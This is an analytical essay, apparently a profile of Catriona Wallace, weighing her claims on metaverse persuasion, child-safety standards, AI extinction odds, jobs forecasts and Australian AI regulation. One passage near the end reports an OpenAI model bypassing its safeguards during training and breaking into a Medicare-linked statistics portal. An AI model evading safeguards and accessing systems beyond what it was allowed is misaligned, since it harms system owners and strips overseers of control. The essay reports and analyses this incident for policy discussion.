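The case for behavioural privacy has strong support. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing the VR game Beat Saber. A model trained on five minutes of movement per person could pick the right player out of the whole group 94 per cent of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73 per cent of the time from ten seconds. Rosenberg co-wrote the paper, but the result is clear. It also supports regulating storage, since identifying a user by their movements requires an earlier recording of them.

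The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or the AI model GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts, it had no statistically significant advantage. These results are close to what Rosenberg predicted.

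*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found by contrast that personalisation added less than one percentage point of opinion change. It tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and tended to be less accurate. If this also holds for selling cars, denying the salesperson Maya's profile would make it only a little less persuasive, and a rule about false claims might protect her better than any of the four rights.

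Labels may also be less effective than Wallace and Rosenberg hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read policy arguments written by AI. Most participants believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the arguments persuaded them. A label that says "paid advertisement" might work better, because it reveals a motive.

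None of these persuasion experiments took place in VR or measured anyone's pulse, so they don't test the most alarming part of the theory, a salesperson that reads emotions. Such a salesperson may not read them well, since a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that facial movements vary too much between people and situations to be a reliable guide to emotion. But it only needs a signal that predicts whether Maya will buy, even if it can't tell what she feels, and Rosenberg's loop could find one by trial and error.

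### Crimes in the "darkverse"

When the white paper came out, Wallace said in Standards Australia's *Metaverse risks & consumer safety requirements highlighted in new whitepaper* (2023) that avatars run by generative AI in the "darkverse" had already "been used to groom and blackmail children". Wallace cited no case, police force or study. The security company Trend Micro had used "darkverse" in 2022 for a hidden criminal part of the metaverse that it expected to develop.

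The Alliance's own work undercuts the claim. Its policing paper, published a month later in June 2023 after a session with speakers from Interpol and the Australian Federal Police, left out darkverse crimes because they "require further research". It listed manipulation through AI avatars among the crimes that participants anticipated but had not yet seen. By November, participants were saying that the metaverse had given existing criminals new opportunities but had not produced new groups of criminals.

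Wallace could point to risks to children outside the darkverse. The white paper cites a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which recorded abusive behaviour about once every seven minutes in VRChat, a popular and open social app. Human users committed the abuse, which included sexual harassment of minors.

### From the white paper to a children's standard

Standards Australia said in May 2023 that it intended to form an expert committee in response to the white paper. A committee called MV-002 Metaverse Project later wrote a standard, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Landmark Standard to Empower and Protect Children in the Metaverse*. The draft came out in December 2024 and the final version, AS 5402:2025, on 27 June 2025. It is voluntary, as Australian standards are unless a law refers to them.

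Standards Australia's 72-page standard, *Children's Safety in the Metaverse* (2025), covers harassment and grooming, moderation, age checks, privacy, parental controls and education, but doesn't name any of the four rights. Its privacy chapter deals with the subject of the emotional and behavioural rights, covering data from headsets and sensors, consent and responsible AI. The closest it comes to authenticity and agency is its advice on avoiding "dark patterns", designs that trick users into acting against their own interests. But these are recommendations about children, and the headings don't indicate a ban on emotional profiling or real-time persuasion loops.

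The white paper's material on child safety is much closer to the standard. Wallace and Rosenberg listed seven kinds of child safety standard, and five of them (age verification, moderation, parental controls, education and data protection) have their own chapters or sections in AS 5402. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because anyone writing about children online might have chosen the same subjects. Still, Wallace and Rosenberg did suggest adding a focus on children, and Standards Australia seems to have kept that focus and dropped their main recommendation.

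It is unclear whether the Alliance helped draft the standard. Standards Australia's announcement of the draft, *Virtual fight for kids' safety* (2024), quotes two outside experts, and its announcement of the final version (Standards Australia, 2025) quotes the eSafety Commissioner. Neither announcement mentions Wallace or the Alliance. Wallace can fairly be credited with leading the paper that prompted the committee, but not with writing the standard.

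Both announcements rely on a survey of 1,000 parents and 300 teachers with some odd results. Although 70 per cent of teachers didn't know or weren't sure what the metaverse was, 75 per cent said their pupils used it for education. Among parents, 83 per cent were unsure what it was, but 94 per cent wanted standards for it. The often-repeated figure that two-thirds of metaverse users are under 16 can't have come from this survey, because Standards Australia was already using that figure in May 2023.

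The fullest public criticism of the draft came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by large technology companies. In its *Comments to Standards Australia Regarding Children’s Safety in the Metaverse* (2025), ITIF supported most of the draft but opposed requiring the strictest settings by default for children. It argued that many families never change the defaults, so children would miss useful features such as personalised recommendations. ITIF would keep limits on who can message a child and leave screen time and recommendations to parents. It also proposed a "child flag" that parents could switch on in a device's operating system, with apps treating everyone else as an adult.

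The flag would spare adults from proving their age, but it depends on parents knowing they need it. The survey suggests many wouldn't, and ITIF itself points out that families often share one headset under an adult's account. Standards Australia doesn't appear to have replied publicly. The final standard has a section on device-level controls, where a child flag would fit, but its headings don't show whether the comments changed anything.

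Binding rules have come from elsewhere. eSafety's *Immersive technologies position statement* (2025) explains that the regulator's industry codes are enforceable, though they were written for material such as child sexual exploitation, not persuasion. In September 2025 Roblox, a popular platform for user-made games, agreed with the regulator to make Australian under-16s' accounts private by default and to stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent. The closest equivalent to the privacy rights is a draft reform of the Privacy Act. According to *Digital Bytes* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm JWS, it would widen the definition of sensitive information and require every collection or use of personal data to be "fair and reasonable". That is weaker than a ban on profiling, but companies would have to obey it if parliament passed it.

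### The forecast of mainstream use

The Alliance's urgency rested on its October 2022 forecast that the metaverse would reach mainstream use in three to five years, or by October 2027 at the latest. Yet in June 2023 it wrote that almost half a billion people were already using the metaverse regularly. The figure came from a consultancy's count of monthly users, and for the total to be that large, most of them must have been playing games on ordinary screens.

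The white paper also defines the metaverse inconsistently. It names Roblox, with 58 million daily users in 2022, as one of the largest metaverse platforms, but a page later lists it among closed worlds that "are not the Metaverse". It says Meta's Horizon Worlds aimed for 500,000 daily users and did not reach 200,000. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed those figures in October 2022, gave them as monthly users, so daily use was considerably lower.

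If Roblox counts, the metaverse was mainstream before the Alliance made its forecast. It has grown since, and Roblox reported 151.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. If the metaverse means the immersive worlds that Rosenberg warned about, the forecast is failing with ten months to go. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta decided to remove Horizon Worlds from its headsets and keep it only on phones, then partly reversed the decision within days. By November Meta had begun removing the Worlds feed from its main Horizon phone app too. An earlier report, *Meta Is Working To Spin Off Worlds From The Horizon Mobile App* (Luna, 2026), found signs of a separate app for Worlds, which is now mostly a collection of mobile games.

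The two groups of users face different risks. A child playing Roblox on a tablet can meet a predator, but the tablet doesn't track the child's pupil dilation. The Alliance used the large audience of the first kind of metaverse to argue for urgent action on the dangers of the second.

Wallace and Rosenberg had a reasonable argument for acting early anyway. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and that the technology is hard to change once people depend on it. Early rules will therefore sometimes address things that never arrive. In this case, the talking software arrived without the virtual world. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the policy think tank, and a chatbot can run Rosenberg's loop on text alone. Of the four rights, human agency would be the easiest to apply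 to chatbots, though it also most needs a tighter definition.

The Alliance appears to be dormant. Its *Resources* page lists no Alliance papers from after 2023, and none from the third policing session it planned. In September 2026, its website still had registration invitations for two events held in October 2023.

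## "Checkmate Humanity", warnings of extinction and calls for regulation

In August 2022, a month after launching the Responsible Metaverse Alliance, Wallace published *Checkmate Humanity: The How and Why of Responsible AI* with a group of academics. The book covers harms ranging from a bad decision about one person to human extinction, and advises organisations on how to prevent them.

Wallace's main co-authors were Sam Kirshner and Richard Vidgen. Kirshner teaches business analytics at the University of New South Wales, according to Smith School of Business' *Sam Kirshner*. The Book Adviser's *Checkmate Humanity*, a bookseller's listing, also names Tiberio Caetano, Rumtin Sepasspour and Kimberlee Weatherall as contributors, with forewords by Louis Rosenberg and Ed Santow. That makes eight people, while Bookwire counts nine. Neither listing credits chapters to individual authors, so any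 particular passage may not reflect Wallace's own view. Weatherall is a law professor and Sepasspour works on policy for catastrophic risks, so it's a fair guess that they wrote much of the material on regulation and extinction.

The book starts from the idea that AI "by itself can do nothing" and gains agency only when an organisation uses it to make decisions. Harm therefore comes from the technology and the organisation together, which the book calls an "entanglement". People often don't know that AI is involved in a decision about them, so they struggle to recognise the harm or get it corrected. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) later attributed this partly to a lack of laws that require reporting, without which companies have little incentive to admit to problems that could lose them money or damage their reputation.

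The advice to organisations follows from this. One chapter models how a company develops an AI system and builds it into its business processes, and another covers the Responsible AI Index, which Wallace co-owns. The most useful idea in the listing is that people and automated systems fail in different ways and so need different kinds of oversight. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a scoring model. Tired loan officers make scattered mistakes, which spot checks and appeals can catch. A faulty model makes the same mistake about every applicant of a certain kind. No single file looks odd, so the bank would have to compare outcomes across thousands of files to notice.

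### The "world's first" taxonomy

According to the Book Adviser's listing, the book contains "the world's first taxonomy of AI harms", ranging from individual harms to existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). A wrongly refused loan would sit near the bottom of such a scale, and a flood of fake news before an election somewhere in the middle.

The claim to be first is wrong as worded. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a report that sorted 21 risks from language models into six areas, such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. In June 2022, two months before *Checkmate Humanity* came out, they presented a version at a conference and explicitly called it a taxonomy. ForHumanity (2022), a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, was on version 2.1 of its AI risk taxonomy that year. The computer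 scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published a *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* in 2015, which classified dangerous systems by when and why they became dangerous.

DeepMind's taxonomy covered only language models and left out extinction, while Yampolskiy's was about dangerous systems and had little to do with harms such as refused loans. *Checkmate Humanity* may have been the first to put the whole range on one scale, but the listing makes a broader claim. The bookseller's own reviewer, kelsey (2026), in *Checkmate Humanity*, recommended the framework "whether or not you buy that particular claim".

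Being first would matter little now, because the field already has plenty of taxonomies. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They found that authors used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, so a new taxonomy is useful mainly if it helps people agree on terms.

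### One chance in ten

Wallace's warnings became starker with the next book, *Rapid Transformation* (2025), which is about leadership. While promoting it that October, Wallace called AI "the number one existential risk humanity faces" and put the chance of humanity "being wiped out by AI" before 2100 at one in ten. In *Dr. Catriona Wallace on AI’s Existential Risks*, an interview for the website Women Love Tech, Foyster (2025) attributes the odds only to "Oxford University research". Wallace repeats the figure on a podcast from W2D1 Media.

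The most likely source is *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at one in ten over the next hundred years. This was his highest estimate for any single danger, which matches the "number one" ranking, and was well above his estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics.

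Wallace's version uses a different date from Ord's, but this matters little. If the risk were spread evenly over Ord's century, the chance for the years 2025 to 2100 would be about 7.5 per cent instead of 10, and Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Wallace's version also describes a different event, which matters more. An existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so the chance of everyone being "wiped out" must be lower than the chance of a catastrophe. The word "research" also suggests a study with data, but the number is one well-informed person's judgement.

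Ord's one-in-ten odds also cover only two of the four threats that Foyster lists from the interview: systems that act on their own and accidents from misaligned technology. Wallace also attaches the odds to AI that multiplies misinformation, bias and conflict, and to bad actors who misuse AI.

Another Oxford figure does use Wallace's end date of 2100. At a conference there in 2008, the institute asked participants how likely superintelligent AI was to cause human extinction by then, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In the largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, the median was also 5 per cent for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. But between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. One in ten is therefore a fairly high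 estimate among researchers, but it is not a fringe view.

Prominent people gave higher estimates in 2025 and 2026. Fortune (2026) reported estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Manx Radio reported one by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The University of Queensland (2026) published a survey of experts who judged the risk over a much shorter period. These figures look similar but are estimates of different things.

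| Source of estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | AI wipes out humanity | To 2100 | 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Hinton | Extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | A decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei | The future goes "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
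| Queensland survey | A catastrophe, such as a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than Wallace's because it assigns at least as much risk to ten years as hers does to seventy-five. The Queensland figure is the least comparable, since a single bad hurricane can cost US$100 billion and the world could suffer a "catastrophe" of that size without changing much.

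Hinton made the best objection to these numbers when he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). We can trust a weather forecaster whose thousands of forecasts have come true about as often as predicted, but nobody can build such a record on extinction. The guesses also vary widely. Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who like Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would tell Fortune only that the risk is "not zero".

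Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) offers a partial reply. Inside an AI lab, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If a plane manufacturer's head of safety gave that number, the manufacturer should have to show that the plane is safe before it flies, even if the real figure were 3 per cent.

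This seems right to me as an argument about who should carry the burden of proof. It does less to justify Wallace's wording, which presents a rough judgement as a research finding. Saying "A leading Oxford philosopher guessed one in ten, and many researchers agree that it could be that high" would give just as good a reason to act.

### Healing the leaders

Wallace's remedy in *Rapid Transformation* begins with leaders, who "must be healed, cleansed, connected, and protective," as Wallace told Foyster. Wallace wants them to heal from personal trauma, give up addictions and destructive habits, connect with family, community and nature, and protect vulnerable people and the planet. Wallace thinks psychedelics, used responsibly and in the right setting, can speed this up. The idea comes partly from personal experience. TEDxSydney's speaker biography describes Wallace's training with the Shipibo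 people in Peru, and W2D1 Media's podcast covers Wallace's decision to take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, on the day of leaving Flamingo.

The book also proposes "digital animism", the idea that AI is becoming a kind of new species and that people who treat it with love and respect may have a better chance of coexisting with it. This differs greatly from *Checkmate Humanity*, which described AI as unable to do anything until an organisation adopted it.

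The focus on leaders has some merit, because a few executives decide when to release the most powerful systems and the law leaves them a lot of discretion. But the interview offers no evidence that healed leaders make safer decisions about AI, and clinical trials of psychedelics have mostly tested a different question, whether the drugs treat illnesses such as depression. Competition is the larger problem, because a wise and compassionate chief executive who delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a less wise rival. The experts in the Queensland survey put competitive pressure among their top priorities, along with cyberattacks, weapons development and failures of governance.

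Regulation can help with this because it binds the competitors too. Wallace appears to see the two remedies as complementary, and told Foyster about working with lawmakers and Interpol towards stronger global rules. Leaders who care about safety might also be less likely to lobby against such rules. But if only one remedy were available, binding rules would be the better choice, since they don't depend on every leader having changed.

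Timing is a problem for both. "We don't have decades to figure this out — we have maybe a year," Wallace said in October 2025. That year has passed. Wallace presumably meant to urge people to hurry, but deadlines like this make later warnings easier to dismiss.

### Forecasts about jobs and a divided humanity

Some of Wallace's other forecasts are easier to check. Westpac reported that in July 2019 Wallace predicted AI would remove 1.8 million jobs within two years and create 2.3 million. These numbers, which imply a net gain of half a million jobs, match Gartner's 2017 worldwide forecast for 2020.

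Wallace reportedly made a far gloomier forecast in 2020, that AI would probably replace 40 per cent of jobs within five years. Australia had about 13 million people in work at the start of 2020, so if she meant Australia, she was predicting that AI would replace about five million jobs. By the end of 2025, more than 14 million Australians were in work, and unemployment had stayed between about 4 and 4.5 per cent all year. These totals can't show exactly how many jobs AI replaced, because new jobs can hide losses. But AI would have had to replace a million jobs a year from the start, and ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022. The forecast was wrong by a wide margin, at least on its timing.

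In VISION by Protiviti's *Checkmate humanity* (2023), a consulting firm's podcast, the host asked Wallace to imagine 2035. Wallace predicted a "bifurcation of humanity" into people who embrace transhumanism, by which Wallace meant putting technology into their bodies and becoming enmeshed with their digital selves, and people who choose "organic experiences". Wallace, who lives half the time in Byron Bay, a coastal town with a strong alternative culture, expected many people there to refuse the technology. Wallace was "super excited" about the first path and would have had an earpiece implanted the next day if possible.

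Wallace supported the prediction by saying that a species goes extinct if it doesn't split in two. This is biologically wrong, because a species can also survive by adapting as a whole or by staying where conditions suit it. People also seem more likely to make a wide range of choices about implants than to divide into two camps. Those with pacemakers and cochlear implants don't form a separate branch of humanity, and someone might accept a hearing implant but refuse a brain chip. Access could still divide people if the most useful implants were expensive.

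### From "don't wait" to binding rules

Wallace's views on AI law have changed considerably since 2019. In the Westpac interview that July, Wallace told companies not to wait for government to dictate their ethics, because the technology was moving much faster than the law and it wasn't clear whether governments should regulate code or algorithms. "To a degree the train has already left the station," Wallace said, so organisations and their vendors, of which Flamingo was one, had to lead.

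By February 2020, Wallace was complaining about the lack of law on AI. Gillezeau quoted her as saying that there was "nothing for me as a vendor" that set out "a clear legal path", and that Australia therefore had little control over how AI was developed and used. She feared that this would lead to more data breaches and discriminatory systems over the next twelve months. Her complaint was partly commercial, since a small company selling software to banks would benefit from clear rules about what it could sell.

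Wallace later described the change as a conversion. "I would've not wanted regulation when I was a startup entrepreneur," Wallace told the Protiviti podcast in 2023, before calling regulation "absolutely imperative" for virtual worlds. But in the 2020 interview, Wallace asked for a clearer legal path while still an executive director of Flamingo. Wallace therefore seems to have changed position gradually, and before leaving the company.

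Wallace's broad current demands include making technology companies accountable for harm, passing stronger AI laws and protecting children online, citing chatbots that have encouraged self-harm. These demands are reasonable but poorly suited to the extinction risk Wallace warns about. A law that makes chatbots safer for teenagers would do little to stop a company from building a system it can't control. Preventing that would call for outside testing of the most powerful models, security during training, and an authority that can punish developers who ignore the rules. Wallace doesn't go into that detail in interviews.

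### The case for existing law

Until recently, the Australian government preferred to rely mostly on existing laws. It proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 but left them out of its National AI Plan in December 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of that plan, favours protections that are "proportionate, targeted and responsive", with new laws "where needed".

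This approach has considerable advantages. A bank that discriminates breaks the law whether it uses a spreadsheet or a neural network, and courts and regulators already understand the rules. A general AI law can also go out of date quickly. If Australia had passed one in 2020, when Wallace complained of a gap, it would have been designed for loan-scoring software and simple chatbots. The European Union published a draft AI law in 2021 and had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

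The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in February 2026 that new harms were emerging that nobody had considered when writing Australia's existing laws, according to Michael West Media's *Warning of ‘supercharged harm’ from unregulated AI*. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) complained in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government's plan contained little more than a single dot point on safety, and that the government had scrapped its proposed advisory body of AI experts.

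Walsh soon had a strong example. In June 2026, an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and broke into a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the government in September, by emailing a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the effect on the systems was minor but the delay was "completely unacceptable".

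Existing law fits this case badly. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge. The case undercuts the claim in *Checkmate Humanity* that AI gains agency only once an organisation adopts it for decision-making, because this model was still in training. The case supports Wallace's warning to Foyster, eight months before the breach, about systems that act on their own.

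### Where Australian regulation stands

The government had begun to change course before it learned of the breach. In July 2026 it created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and promised a set of national standards. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton expected the standards to become law early in 2027. The government also announced consumer protections that month, which Rowland, Wells and colleagues set out in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Weatherall, a contributor to *Checkmate Humanity*, welcomed the government's new attention to risk but called for more ambition.

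The breach led to stricter proposals. A review made 18 recommendations, including compulsory incident reporting and criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all of them on 10 November and announced a regulator for frontier AI, the most advanced models. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes the result as a series of separate duties, each with its own timetable.

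| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy rule on automated decisions | Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people | Starts on 10 December |
| Digital duty of care | Companies must build in safety by design and deal with potential harms in advance | Draft bill |
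| Wider privacy reform | Stronger protection of personal data | Draft bill |
| National AI standards | Rules for large data centres, and safety conditions for training frontier models | Legislation planned for early 2027 |
| Frontier AI safety law | Independent evaluation, security controls, published safety frameworks and rapid reporting of incidents, with a regulator and penalties | Announced on 10 November |

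Neely points out that the first of these applies even when a human reviews the software's output, so a bank can't avoid the rule by asking an employee to approve the model's recommendations. But the rule only requires disclosure and doesn't require the decision to be fair.

The digital duty of care, which emphasises safety by design, comes closest to what Wallace has asked for. The frontier law better fits the extinction warning, and it would close the reporting gap that the Medicare breach exposed. However, the law's reach may be limited. The government wants it to cover frontier companies operating in Australia, but most of them train their models overseas, and a model can break into an Australian website from anywhere. Enforcement will probably depend on how much these companies value their Australian business. OpenAI, at least, has a stake in the country through its involvement in building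 a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney.
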